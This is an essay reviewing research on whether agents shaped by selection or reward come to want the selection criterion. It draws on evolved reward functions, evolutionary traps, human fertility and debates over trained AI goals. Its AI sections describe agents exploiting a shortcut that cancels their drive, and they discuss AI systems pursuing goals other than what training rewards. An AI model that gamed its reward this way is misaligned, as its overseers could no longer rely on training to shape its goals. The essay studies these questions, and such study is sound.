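A moving benchmark makes happiness a poor guide to long-term decisions. Suppose the hunter can live in a rich valley, where the best method brings 80, or a poor one, where it brings 50. Average happiness will be 0.5 in either place, so a hunter who foresaw this would have no reason to prefer the rich valley. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, use this problem to explain why the utility that drives a choice (*decision utility*) might differ from the utility the person gets afterwards (*experienced utility*).

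Their model has two periods. The individual chooses an action x₁, and chance adds a shock s₁. It then chooses x₂, knowing how the first period turned out, and chance adds s₂. Total fitness is

z = z₁ + [γz₁ + f₂(x₁, x₂) + s₂], where z₁ = f₁(x₁) + s₁.

The term γz₁ allows early success to carry over, as when a well-fed animal stays healthier. The individual has one utility function of z in the first period and another in the second, which may depend on z₁. If individuals could detect any difference in utility, both functions could equal z, or a scaled-down z if utility is bounded, and the individual's utility would be fitness. If individuals sometimes confuse close utilities, they do better when the steep part of the second function shifts with z₁. The first function must not include that shift, because it would distort the earlier choice.

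In the example, the hunter can compare the valleys using a benchmark of 80. The rich valley exceeds it half the time and the poor one about once in a thousand times. The hunter moves to the rich valley and ends up no happier on average than in the poor one.

Robson and Samuelson connect their result with a 1998 study by David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman, in which people expected to be happier in California although Californians were no happier than anyone else. They support the limit on utility with experiments in which the firing rate of neurons in the brain's pleasure centres stopped rising once electrical stimulation became strong enough. Their result may explain the California finding, but people may also misjudge how happy they would be there because the question makes them think about the weather. The model also assumes that an individual's fitness does not depend on what others do,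 so it leaves out games in which preferences evolve because of their effect on other players.

### The optimal reward problem

Computer scientists have studied the same question with learning programs, where they can try out thousands of goals and count the results. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate two things that reinforcement learning usually treats as one. A fitness function F scores the agent's whole life. A reward function r supplies the numbers from which the agent learns while it lives. For a given learner, a set R of possible reward functions and a range of environments, the *optimal reward function* is

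r* = the r in R that maximises the average of F(h),

where h is the history of one lifetime that the learner spends, with reward r, in an environment drawn at random.

R includes the *fitness-based reward*, which rewards the agent for fitness as it gains it, so the optimal reward can't do worse than the fitness-based one. Whether it does better depends on the learner, because reward affects fitness only through behaviour. If an agent with the fitness-based reward already acts as well as any agent in its position could, from its first step to its last, no other reward can improve on that. But real learners start out ignorant and have limited time, and some could never represent the best behaviour. A different reward might lead them to score higher on F.

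One way to help such a learner is to add hints that cancel out. A designer gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds

γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state)

to the reward at each step, where γ is the rate at which the learner discounts later reward. Over a whole path, the terms in the middle cancel. The best behaviour therefore stays the same, and only the speed of learning changes. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, point out that designers may also want a reward that changes the best behaviour, because a limited learner may then end up closer to what they want.

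### Hunger and thirst

Singh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated animal in a 6 by 6 grid, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. One corner has food and another has water. Their positions differ between environments but stay fixed for the animal's lifetime of 75,000 steps. The animal can move in four directions, eat and drink. Eating removes its hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds one to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the animal can't eat while it is thirsty, and after a drink its thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

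The agent learns by Q-learning. It keeps an estimate of the discounted reward that will follow each action in each state. After each step, it moves the estimate for its last action towards the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the new state. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random.

The reward depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. The experimenters tried 3,240 ways of giving these four combinations a value between −1 and 1, and measured the average fitness of learners with each. The best reward function was:

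| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. The reward there is 0.04 lower when the agent is also thirsty, although thirst does not appear in the fitness function. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst too. The size of the penalty also mattered. Some reward functions kept agents free of thirst for much more of their lives, but those agents spent too little time eating.

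The thirst penalty probably helps because the reward improves as soon as the agent drinks. With a fitness-based reward, the estimated value of drinking rises only after the agent has drunk, reached the food and eaten before its thirst returned, and after later updates have passed that reward back along the route. If an untrained agent takes 50 steps to wander from the water to the food, it has only a 0.5% chance of arriving without thirst.

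The simplest fitness-based reward, which is positive when the agent eats and zero otherwise, did very badly. Singh and colleagues think this is because it is never negative. The agent's estimates of each action's value start near zero, so if hunger brings a negative reward, actions it has tried soon look worse than those it hasn't, and it explores. A reward of zero doesn't lower the estimates this way, so it doesn't prompt the agent to try something new.

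In a second experiment, the agent had to open boxes to get food and eat it on the next step, before it escaped. In one version the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the agent could not gain any fitness in that time. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. Agents with this reward kept opening boxes throughout the empty period, which an observer might have called play, and ate at nearly their full rate as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward had to learn at that point that boxes were worth opening.

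### When fitness is a bad reward

A learner can also have a defect that more time would not fix. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues put a simulated bird in a small maze of three dead-end corridors. Whenever the bird eats a worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, and the bird can't see it until it reaches the worm's square. The bird can plan any number of steps ahead, but its model of the world ignores where it has recently been. If it has found worms at the end of a corridor before, it predicts that it will find one there again, even when it has just looked.

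With the fitness-based reward, the bird got stuck and ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate 60.5. The best reward weighted eating at 0.147 and doing something the bird had not recently done in the same situation at 0.989. With this reward, the bird searched the corridors systematically and ate 408.7 worms. Its model was just as faulty, but the reward for novelty kept it from waiting in the wrong place.

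In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010), Sorg, Singh and Lewis let the bird see the worm but limited how far ahead it could plan. From the worst starting point, a bird has to look eight steps ahead to foresee a meal. Birds that planned eight or more steps ahead behaved optimally with the fitness-based reward, so no other reward could improve on it. Birds that didn't plan at all acted at random whatever their reward. For birds between these extremes, a reward for novelty helped a great deal, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning.

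### Evolving and learning rewards

In these experiments, the programmers wrote the fitness function and compared candidate rewards themselves. In David Ackley and Michael Littman's 1991 simulation, selection instead depended on which agents survived and reproduced in a simulated world. Each agent inherited two neural networks. The evaluation network stayed fixed for life and scored the agent's situation. The action network controlled the agent's behaviour and learned during life to bring about situations with higher scores. Because offspring inherited both networks with mutations, a population could evolve what its members sought as well as how they behaved at birth. Populations that both evolved and learned were more likely to last until the end of the simulation than those that did only one.

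Ackley and Littman evolved an evaluation network that assigned values to situations directly. As Singh and colleagues note, this is slightly different from evolving a reward in the usual sense. In reinforcement learning, the agent normally learns these values itself.

Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021), in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, evolved rewards for the video game Pong. The reward could be 0 or 1 in each of three zones: behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles, and behind the agent's own. After every million steps of training, they removed the rewards whose learners had done worst on each of three criteria. When the criterion was winning points, the surviving reward was 1 only behind the opponent's paddle. When it was keeping the ball in play, the surviving reward encouraged both that and scoring. When it was losing points, the surviving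 reward was 0 in every zone. A learner that gets no reward doesn't learn to hit the ball, so it does well on this criterion without having losing as a goal. Several other rewards did about as well, mostly because they were too confusing to learn from.

Trying out every candidate becomes impossible when the reward function is itself a large neural network. Zheng and colleagues' 2018 method uses gradients for this. It works out how a small change in the reward function would change what the agent learns, and through that its score on the real task, and then adjusts the reward function to raise the score. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, score the agent over a lifetime of many episodes,

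G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where these r's are the rewards of the real task. The learned reward can depend on everything that has happened in that lifetime. It could, for instance, pay the agent for entering a room only until it has found out what is there. The learned rewards also worked for other kinds of learner, and after changes in how the environment responded to actions.

### New tasks and a shortcut

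A proxy goal that works because it fits the environments where selection took place may fail elsewhere. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this in simple grid worlds where an agent picks up objects and opens doors. Metoyer published the search method and all the main statistical tests before running the search in late October 2026, so that the results could not influence the choice of tests.

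Each candidate reward consists of four needs. Their matching events are seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and changing the state of a door or box. Each need h is a number between 0 and 1. It starts at 0.5, may grow at every step, and falls when its event occurs. The agent's drive is

V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²,

and at every step it earns the amount by which V has fallen, on top of the reward for completing the task. The search has to set twelve numbers: a weight, a rate of growth and an amount of relief for each need.

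An evolutionary algorithm and a random search each tried 120 candidate rewards on two training tasks, DoorKey and UnlockPickup. Metoyer then trained fresh agents with the best reward from each search, on those two tasks and on a third, KeyCorridor, that neither search had used. The scores below are success rates averaged over the whole of training, from twenty runs each. The last row is a reward Metoyer designed by hand for an earlier paper.

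| Reward added to the task reward | KeyCorridor (new) | DoorKey | UnlockPickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | 0.457 | 0.837 | 0.349 |
| Random search | 0.298 | 0.867 | 0.294 |
| None | 0.004 | 0.286 | 0.003 |
| Bonus for novelty | 0.064 | 0.603 | 0.006 |
| Hand-designed needs | 0.768 | 0.903 | 0.073 |

On KeyCorridor, the evolved reward beat the other searched reward, the novelty bonus and the task reward alone, as Metoyer had predicted. But only four of its twenty runs learned to solve the task reliably, compared with all twenty for the hand-designed reward. The hand-designed reward had an advantage there because Metoyer had specified which events mattered: picking up the key and opening the locked door. On UnlockPickup, where it used general events, it did much worse than the evolved reward.

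Seven of the nine comparisons that Metoyer registered came out as predicted. The two failed predictions were that the evolved reward would beat the randomly found one on the training tasks. The evolved reward scored 0.692 during the search but only 0.596 on fresh runs. Picking the winner from a few noisy runs favours lucky candidates, much as very strict selection favoured lucky individuals in Talyigás and colleagues' model. Luck may not be the full explanation, since the best candidates from the random search scored higher on fresh runs.

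Metoyer then gave agents on DoorKey an extra action that set all four needs to zero without penalty. Because the evolved reward had only positive weights, an agent that took this action received the reward for eliminating its whole drive at once, and Metoyer predicted that learning would collapse. The average score fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the score of agents with no added reward. Four of twenty runs learned to solve the task reliably, compared with all twenty without the extra action.

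The shortcut hardly increased the agents' evolved reward per episode, which rose from 0.592 to 0.637. But the evolved reward counts the first pickup, the first drop and the first door or box only once per episode. An agent that presses the button at the start collects those rewards in advance, and then has no reward left to lead it towards the key. It is less clear that the agents were pursuing the shortcut. Late in training they used it on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from choosing at random among seven actions.

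These results come from one new task, one learning algorithm, and one reward tested against one shortcut. The reward failed because no candidate encountered the shortcut during the search, so the search could not remove rewards that were vulnerable to it. An animal's tastes can mislead it in a similar way when its surroundings change.

### Giving a capable agent the goal of fitness

If proxy goals make up for an agent's limits, a more capable agent might do better with fitness itself as its goal. The models support this up to a point. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an individual who understands the world perfectly should value only descendants. In Robson and Samuelson's, an individual with unlimited powers of discrimination can have fitness as its utility. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that agents without limits never gain from a reward other than the designer's own goal.

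But removing the limit on planning was of little use without the right information. Sorg and colleagues also tested a bird that could plan without limit but couldn't see distant worms. Per 100,000 steps, it ate about one worm with the fitness-based reward and about 7,450 with the best novelty reward, while a bird that acted at random ate 600. A bird that also kept track of the corridors it had searched ate about 11,500. For a real animal, the missing information includes how its everyday actions affect its number of descendants, which no individual can measure in one lifetime.

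The models suggest that proxy goals should fade gradually where understanding improves gradually. In the fruit example, the taste for fruit is most useful at a strength of about 0.44 offspring when the animal's estimates have an error of 0.2. If the error halves, the best strength is 0.11, and if it halves again, 0.03. Selection needs many generations to make such adjustments, so a species whose understanding grew quickly would keep its old tastes for a long time.

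Some authors doubt that fitness could serve as a goal at all. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) argues that no single reward can represent persistence through replication, because organisms in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, have no common ranking. However, an animal choosing a nest site needs to rank only its own options, and it could rank them by expected descendants. Heylighen argues that a complete utility function would have to cover more interacting variables than any computer could evaluate. That rules out an exact calculation, but an agent could still use rough estimates to pursue fitness, as a chess program does to pursue a win.

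Programmers can supply the missing information in a simulation. In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) reward agents for the survival and reproduction of their genes, including copies in relatives. In two simple environments, their agents became better at surviving and reproducing than agents from a leading evolutionary algorithm. That algorithm uses only the final result of an agent's life, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the reward from the benefit of learning. It also doesn't test the fitness-aligned reward against an evolved proxy. Abrantes and colleagues acknowledge that such a reward is possible only in a simulation, where something outside the agent can define it.

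Even an agent with a perfect fitness reward may not end up with fitness as its internal goal. In the hungry–thirsty world, an agent rewarded only for eating must still learn to assign a high value to water in order to eat often.

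## Do humans and other animals pursue fitness?

A goal that served an animal's ancestors can harm the animal once its surroundings change. Biologists call it an *evolutionary trap* when a cue that used to lead animals to a good choice now leads them to a bad one. *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), a piece by the American radio station KUNC, gives the example of hummingbirds that mistook the red insulators on electric fences for flowers and died when they touched the wire.

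### Beetles on bottles, mayflies on roads

Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, reported that male jewel beetles in Western Australia tried to mate with discarded beer bottles. According to KUNC, the biologists then laid four empty bottles on open ground, and two of them attracted beetles within 30 minutes. In total, six males mounted the bottles, and none left until the biologists removed it. Another male stayed on its bottle while ants bit its genitals.

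Males of this species fly, while females stay on the ground. Females are larger than males, golden brown and covered in small dimples. The bottles were also large and golden brown, with small bumps near the base. Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the males responded to the colour and to the light reflected from the bumps. Scientific American's *The beetle and the beer bottle, a tragic love story* adds that wine bottles of a different brown attracted no beetles. This is consistent with a response to colour, but wine bottles also differ from beer bottles in shape, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

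KUNC also reports that breweries removed the bumps after learning that their bottles were harming the beetle population. This part of the story is doubtful, since Scientific American notes that nobody had studied the effect on the population.

In *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998) isolated the cue much better. Mayflies mate in swarms near water, and the females then lay their eggs on its surface. Near Budapest, six species swarmed and mated over a dry asphalt road beside a creek, and the females laid their eggs on the road. A female's packet holds 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and any that she lays on asphalt die.

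The researchers spread sheets of different materials on the road. They then counted the mayflies that landed on a patch of 10 by 10 centimetres in 30 seconds, and repeated the count through the evening. These are the total landings for three of the evenings:

| Evening | Shiny black plastic | Second surface | Third surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 May 1996 | 530 | Shiny white plastic: 10 | Aluminium foil: 4 |
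| 17 June 1996 | 217 | Slightly shiny black cloth: 38 | Matt white cloth: 3 |
| 6 May 1997 | 241 | Matt black cloth: 1 | Matt white cloth: 0 |

The mayflies did not land on the shiny foil or the matt black cloth, so neither shine nor darkness alone attracts them. Kriska and colleagues also found no difference in temperature between the sheets. Like water, black plastic and smooth asphalt reflect strongly *polarised* light, whose waves vibrate mostly in one direction, in this case horizontally. Before people built roads, a mayfly that headed for such light nearly always found water.

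The mayfly may have the goal of laying eggs on water but detect water poorly, or its goal may be horizontally polarised light, a proxy for water. Females often touched the road several times before laying their eggs, so contact with a dry surface did not deter them. This fits both descriptions, because a water detector that ignored touch would produce the same behaviour. On either description, the mayfly does not choose between the road and the creek by comparing how many of its offspring would survive. The difference between a mistake and a proxy goal matters more for animals that can discover their mistakes.

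### Do smaller families leave more descendants?

People who use contraception know what it does, so a faulty detector can't explain why they use it. They might still be maximising fitness. If children in small families get more food, schooling and money, they might have so many more children of their own that the parents end up with more descendants than they would have had with a larger family.

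The effect would have to be large. A couple with two children, each of whom has two, has four grandchildren. A couple with four children would have fewer grandchildren only if those children averaged fewer than one child each.

*When fecundity does not equal fitness*, a 2008 study, used church registers to follow three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, before modern health care. It found evidence of a trade-off between how many children a woman had and how well those children survived and reproduced. A tendency to have fewer children could therefore have benefited some of these families.

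In 1995 the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and colleagues looked for the trade-off in a modern city, using data on 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Children of men with larger families had less education and lower incomes, but the men with the most children still had the most grandchildren.

Two generations might be too few for an advantage in wealth to lead to more descendants. In 2012 Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson published a four-generation study of about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 and their descendants. Those who had few children had descendants who did better at school and earned more, and the benefit was greatest in families that were already well off. Yet having fewer children reduced the number of descendants, with no later increase in grandchildren or great-grandchildren.

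Both studies were observational. Parents who want a big family may pass that wish on to their children, which would lead the studies to overstate how many descendants an extra child adds over several generations. Still, small families had so many fewer descendants that this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

*The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, a 2016 review, compares several evolutionary explanations for the decline. One is that selection never shaped people to choose the best family size, because sex usually led to children before modern contraception. Another, which Kaplan developed, is that parents want to equip their children to do well. Where wages depend on skill, more schooling keeps raising children's earnings, so parents who keep investing for as long as it helps can afford only a few children. Neither explanation treats low fertility as good for fitness. *The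 Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* notes that behavioural ecologists have generally assumed that low fertility in industrial populations is not good for fitness, which may partly explain why they studied these populations less than small-scale societies.

### Recent evidence on fertility and selection

Later research hasn't overturned this picture. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position*, a 2022 study of Chilean women past childbearing age, found that they had 2.7 children on average and that women of higher social position had fewer. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, a 2025 review, still presents both possibilities. Parents in competitive societies may be investing in fewer children to improve those children's long-term reproduction, or having many children and spending less on each may leave more descendants.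 The New Mexican and Swedish data support the second possibility.

Genetic studies show that selection continues in populations with small families. In 2017 Augustine Kong and colleagues examined about 130,000 Icelanders and found that people with more of the genetic variants associated with longer schooling had fewer children. The average genetic score based on these variants had fallen by about a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade. In 2023 Iain Mathieson and colleagues used data on more than 780,000 people to identify 43 regions of the genome associated with how many children people have or with childlessness.

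The traits under selection may also have changed. When most women had as many children as they could, those with a gene that reduced fertility had fewer children. If most couples stop at two, the ability to have ten gives little advantage. *Current global status of male reproductive health*, a 2024 review, suggests that this weaker selection, together with assisted conception, may keep genes for poor fertility in the population. By the same reasoning, inherited differences in how many children people want should now have a greater effect on how many they have.

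### Understanding fitness without wanting it

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that people are clearly not trying to maximise their inclusive fitness, and he tests this with thought experiments. In one, a surgeon offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that is better at finding safe places with plenty of food. If the loss would make you less attractive to mates, the surgeon would compensate for that effect. An agent that wanted only fitness would accept, but Soares expects most people would refuse.

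Another of his tests concerns whether the many people who want and love children are pursuing fitness. He asks whether you would feel that nearly everything of value had gone if your children could move into silicon bodies and leave their DNA behind. In his most extreme case, someone offers to kill you and use your atoms to build a machine that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. A fitness maximiser would consider this about the best offer imaginable.

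Answers to hypothetical offers are weak evidence, but people also turn down real opportunities to have more children. American sperm banks pay their donors, although a man who wanted as many descendants as possible should be willing to pay the sperm bank. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered a man to stop donating sperm after he had fathered at least 550 children through donations. A few men do achieve very high fitness this way, whatever their reasons, but most never try.

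People can also have larger families. Hutterite women, who belong to a North American farming community that rejects contraception, averaged about ten children in the mid-twentieth century. Their neighbours had the same medicine, but most had far fewer children.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky use the argument in "You Don't Get What You Train For", a chapter of their 2025 book about AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their examples include artificial sweeteners and birth control, which let people satisfy an evolved desire without the result that made the desire useful to their ancestors. They conclude that knowing what an AI was trained to do doesn't let developers predict what it will want.

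Soares hopes it is uncontroversial that humans do not maximise fitness, and he separates this from a stronger claim about AI. An AI might value human welfare about as much as people value their inclusive fitness, as one influence among many, and he thinks such an AI would produce a bad future. His reason is that differences between an agent's goals and ours matter more when the agent pursues its goals more powerfully. The evidence about humans supports the first claim much more directly than the second.

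### Humanity as an evolutionary success

Jacob Cannell replies in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that this argument uses the wrong measure. He judges evolution by how many copies of human genes exist, whatever people want. He says humans score more than 10,000 on a scale where a typical great ape species scores 1. *The Selfish Machine* gives a similar impression of human dominance, noting that humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total mass of mammals.

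Cannell also argues from the historical record. If intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations that died out this way, such as cities built by early relatives of the elephant, but we find none. However, the record contains no other species that built a civilisation, successful or not, so we can't use it to estimate how often such species stop reproducing.

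Several commenters objected that Cannell used the wrong score. Selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, whether or not the population grows. In one commenter's example, gene A helps its carriers but lowers everyone's reproduction, like the gene that fouls the water, and gene B does the reverse. A spreads and B disappears, although B would score higher on total numbers.

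Cannell answered that using relative frequency also leads to strange results. A gene that cut a population from a million to ten would have a perfect score if all ten survivors carried it. He added that populations and species also compete, which may remove genes that ruin their carriers' group. His critics accepted that such competition occurs but thought that selection within populations has a much larger effect.

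The critics are right about how selection works within a population, as the cases of falling mean fitness show. A gene that nearly wipes out its species can get a perfect score on the relative measure, which is strange only if evolution ought to be good for the species. The result is also clear for the people at issue, since someone who could raise five children and chooses to raise one reduces their genes' share of the next generation, however large the human population is.

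Population size is also poor evidence of what people want. The population rose from about one billion in 1800 to eight billion in 2022, mainly because fewer children died. The world average fell from about 5 births per woman in the 1950s to 2.25 in 2024, according to the United Nations, which expects the population to peak later this century. People wanted food and living children, and better farming and medicine gave them more of both, so humans became numerous without anyone pursuing the spread of their genes.

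Cannell's last defence is that selection can correct failures. If people's other motives stopped producing enough children, genes that made people consciously want descendants would become more common. Suppose a tenth of a population inherits a strong wish for children and averages 2.4 surviving children, while everyone else averages 1.6. If the wish always passed from parent to child, the share of people who have it would rise to about 14% in one generation and exceed half in the sixth.

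Real wishes about family size are passed on much less reliably, and culture can change them faster than selection can. One commenter pointed out that fertility has fallen as countries grew richer, even in communities with strong beliefs in favour of large families. Selection may eventually produce people who want more children, but that would not show that people want fitness today.

### Several desires about sex and children

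Sotala makes a different objection in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. Sotala thinks the familiar story about contraception leaves out most of what selection gave us. In that story, evolution gave people a desire for sex, sex led to children, and modern contraception broke the link. But a human baby dies unless somebody looks after it for years, so a desire for sex was never enough. People also want to have children and protect them, and they want many other things.

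Limiting family size is not new either. Sotala cites examples from a book on the anthropology of childhood. The Aché, a foraging people in Paraguay, killed about one child in five. One study recorded 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of which ended in infanticide. The Tapirapé of Brazil allowed each family three children. Foragers have to carry their children from camp to camp when they are young and feed them well into their teens, and they tend to have fewer children than farmers, whose children start working early. Cannell adds that condoms of some kind are at least 5,000 years old.

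Sotala argues that people have always weighed children against other things, and that modern conditions have shifted the balance. He cites a 2022 survey in which 22% of people neither had nor wanted children, which means 78% had or wanted them. He also mentions the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is making people live more like foragers again, with smaller families.

This is a good correction to the story about contraception, but infanticide can serve fitness. A mother who can't carry two small children may lose both if she tries, so abandoning the newborn may leave her with more surviving offspring. The same willingness to limit a family has different effects in a country where nearly every child survives and parents could feed several more. A commenter made the related point that people's drives may be unchanged but now produce fewer children because they no longer correspond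 as closely to reproduction.

For most of prehistory the human population hardly grew, so women must have averaged only slightly more than two children who survived to have children themselves. Many women in rich countries now have one or two children, nearly all of whom survive. The number of surviving children has therefore changed much less than the number people could raise if they tried. Sotala is right that people still act on recognisable ancestral desires, but those desires include at most a weak wish to take advantage of every new opportunity to reproduce.

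### What selection "wanted"

Katja Grace, a researcher who works on the risks of AI, questions how people apply the standard of fitness. She suggests that selection in the broadest sense favours whatever comes into existence and lasts, of which genes are only one example. If the standard were only spreading our genes, we ought to have families of fifty in such a rich age. By the broader standard, humans may do extremely well, because they or some important part of them might spread to the stars. She finds this possible success surprising, given that evolution worked through urges suited to life 200,000 years ago.

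One commenter answered that Price's equation has no term for total existence, so natural selection can favour individuals that are driving their own group to extinction. Another found the good match unsurprising, because survival and expansion help with almost any goal. An agent that wants to compose music for a million years has to survive that long. A species might therefore last a very long time without valuing survival or its genes for their own sake.

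A third reply is the most helpful because it also applies to Soares's silicon children. Until now, selection on animals has acted on genes made of DNA. We could describe this history as selection for copies of DNA or for copies of any hereditary material. Both descriptions fit every animal that has ever lived. They differ only for descendants who replace their DNA with something else, and the past doesn't determine which is correct for them. This ambiguity makes it hard to say whether some distant future would count as a success for evolution. It doesn't affect the case of a couple who stop at one child, because they score lower than they could have under either description.

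### One species as evidence

A commenter in another discussion of evolution's "winners" separated two claims that people often run together. In the terms used here, they are:

- An agent that a selection process produced need not want the selection criterion.
- This can be true even if the agent fully understands the criterion and knows that the process produced it.

Evolutionary traps and rats' preference for saccharin support the first claim. Almost any other animal would also support it, since a mayfly, for example, has no concept of fitness and so could hardly want it. But none of these animals can support the second claim, because none understands where its desires came from.

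Only the human evidence bears on the second claim, and some of it only indirectly. The New Mexican and Swedish studies show that people's choices do not maximise their descendants. These results alone don't rule out that parents want as many descendants as possible and wrongly believe that a small family will provide them. Deliberate childlessness is harder to explain as a miscalculation. So is the fact that most men who know about sperm donation don't seek it out, though it requires little of them. Biology students who learn about inclusive fitness don't usually decide to devote their lives to maximising it.

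One clear case is enough to establish the second claim, but not to estimate how often it holds. If only one in twenty species that came to understand fitness failed to want it, the first would still have a 5% chance of failing to want it. So the human case makes very low rates of failure unlikely but leaves a wide range possible. The eight billion people alive are not independent tests, because they inherited largely the same desires from the same ancestors.

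Darwin published his theory in 1859, and Hamilton published his account of inclusive fitness in 1964. Before then, no one could have desired inclusive fitness under that description, so selection had no such desire to favour. The human case therefore shows what can happen when an agent learns what produced its desires only after acquiring them, but it provides little evidence about an agent that understood the criterion while selection was still shaping its goals.

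The simpler idea of having many descendants is much older. Cannell points to the biblical command to be fruitful and multiply, and to the old nobility's concern with bloodlines. Selection has had perhaps a hundred generations to strengthen a desire for descendants among people who could form the idea. Some people do have this desire, but noble families also wanted to keep their estates whole, so they often left most of the property to one heir and married off fewer of their other children.

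## Do trained AI systems pursue what training rewards?

People acquired their desires long before anyone could describe inclusive fitness to them. A language model can learn about its selection criterion, a grader's scores, before those scores have finished shaping it. This is possible because developers first train the model to predict text, including plenty of text about reinforcement learning, and only then train it with rewards. Whether the model comes to pursue high scores is partly an empirical question, and researchers now have some direct evidence.

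### Evolution and gradient descent

Many arguments about the goals of AI systems, including Soares and Yudkowsky's, start from human evolution. Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the analogy fails because evolution and AI training update different things. Evolution changes gene frequencies. Genes build a brain with its own learning process, pleasures and pains, and that brain then learns for decades. When the animal dies, what it learned is lost, except what others learned from it. Gradient descent directly edits the parameters that produce the model's behaviour, and each edit builds on the last.

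Human brains learn much faster than evolution does. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. Pope estimates that even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn passes to the next generation, culture accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. In his view, this explains why human abilities grew so suddenly once culture took hold. The "sharp left turn" in his title is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities grow just as suddenly and the methods for controlling its goals stop working.

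To repeat what evolution did, a developer would have to build a learner whose reward does not depend on human values, give it about a billion times more computation than the process that selects it, and leave it unsupervised. Researchers sometimes train on two levels, as when they search for reward functions, but the imbalance is far smaller. Pope cites a well-known method that used 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner level (the learner) as on the outer level (the process that selects it). Later work matched its performance with almost none of the inner computation.

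Evolution and training also differ in how much information each result provides. A bird's lifetime yields one noisy count of offspring. When a language model learns to predict text, the loss reflects how well it predicted every word, and the gradient gives a direction of change for every parameter. Reinforcement learning is closer to evolution in this respect, because a model may write thousands of words of code and receive only a pass or a fail. That result carries at most one bit of information, and about 0.47 bits on average if the model passes nine times in ten. The algorithm still adjusts every parameter after such a result, whereas evolution depends on useful mutations arising.

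Pope's argument about goals, which is separate from his argument about speed, is that a modern person's brain did its learning in the modern world. Ancestral and modern humans are therefore more like two training runs of the same learner on different data, and it is no surprise if two such runs produce different behaviour. This counts against the common description of contraception as a case of a system trained in one environment and deployed in another.

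*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects to Pope's conclusion that nobody should cite evolution when forecasting AI. It argues that explaining one development in human history does not make the rest irrelevant, and that the same standard would rule out most other arguments from historical comparison. This is a fair reply to Pope's strongest wording, but it does less to defend the use of contraception as a model of how an AI would behave after training.

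Pope thinks learning within a lifetime is a better comparison, though he adds that this is a very low bar. In that comparison, the brain's reward system takes the place of the grader, and the question becomes whether a learner comes to want its own reward signal.

### What a reward does to a network

The simplest algorithm of the kind that developers use on language models is REINFORCE. Suppose a model takes action a in situation s and receives reward r. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters θ by

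Δθ = η (r − b) ∇ ln π(a | s).

Here π(a | s) is the probability the model gave the action, ∇ ln π(a | s) is the direction to move the parameters to raise that probability fastest, and η is the step size. The baseline b is usually the model's recent average reward, and the difference r − b is called the *advantage*. If a model passes 90% of its tests, a pass has an advantage of 0.1 and a failure −0.9. The update makes the actions behind a pass slightly more likely and those behind a failure much less likely.

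Reward enters this formula only as a multiplier, and the update has no term for whether the agent wants it. In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued on these grounds that reward is not what the trained agent optimises for. Reward strengthens whichever computations led to the rewarded act, and these may have nothing to do with reward.

One of Turner's examples is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens computations about trash and bins. Later the robot learns what the button does. It could press the button itself, but that would only make it more likely to press the button again, and nothing in its training has made that attractive. If the robot wants tidy rooms, it even has a reason to leave the button alone, since it would tidy fewer rooms if it spent its time pressing the button.

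Turner defined a *reward optimiser* strictly, as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. He rejected the argument that selecting agents for reward must produce agents that want it, because the same argument would imply that evolution produced people who want inclusive fitness. Some theorems guarantee that certain algorithms find the highest-scoring behaviour, but they assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every situation, which would soon destroy a robot in the real world.

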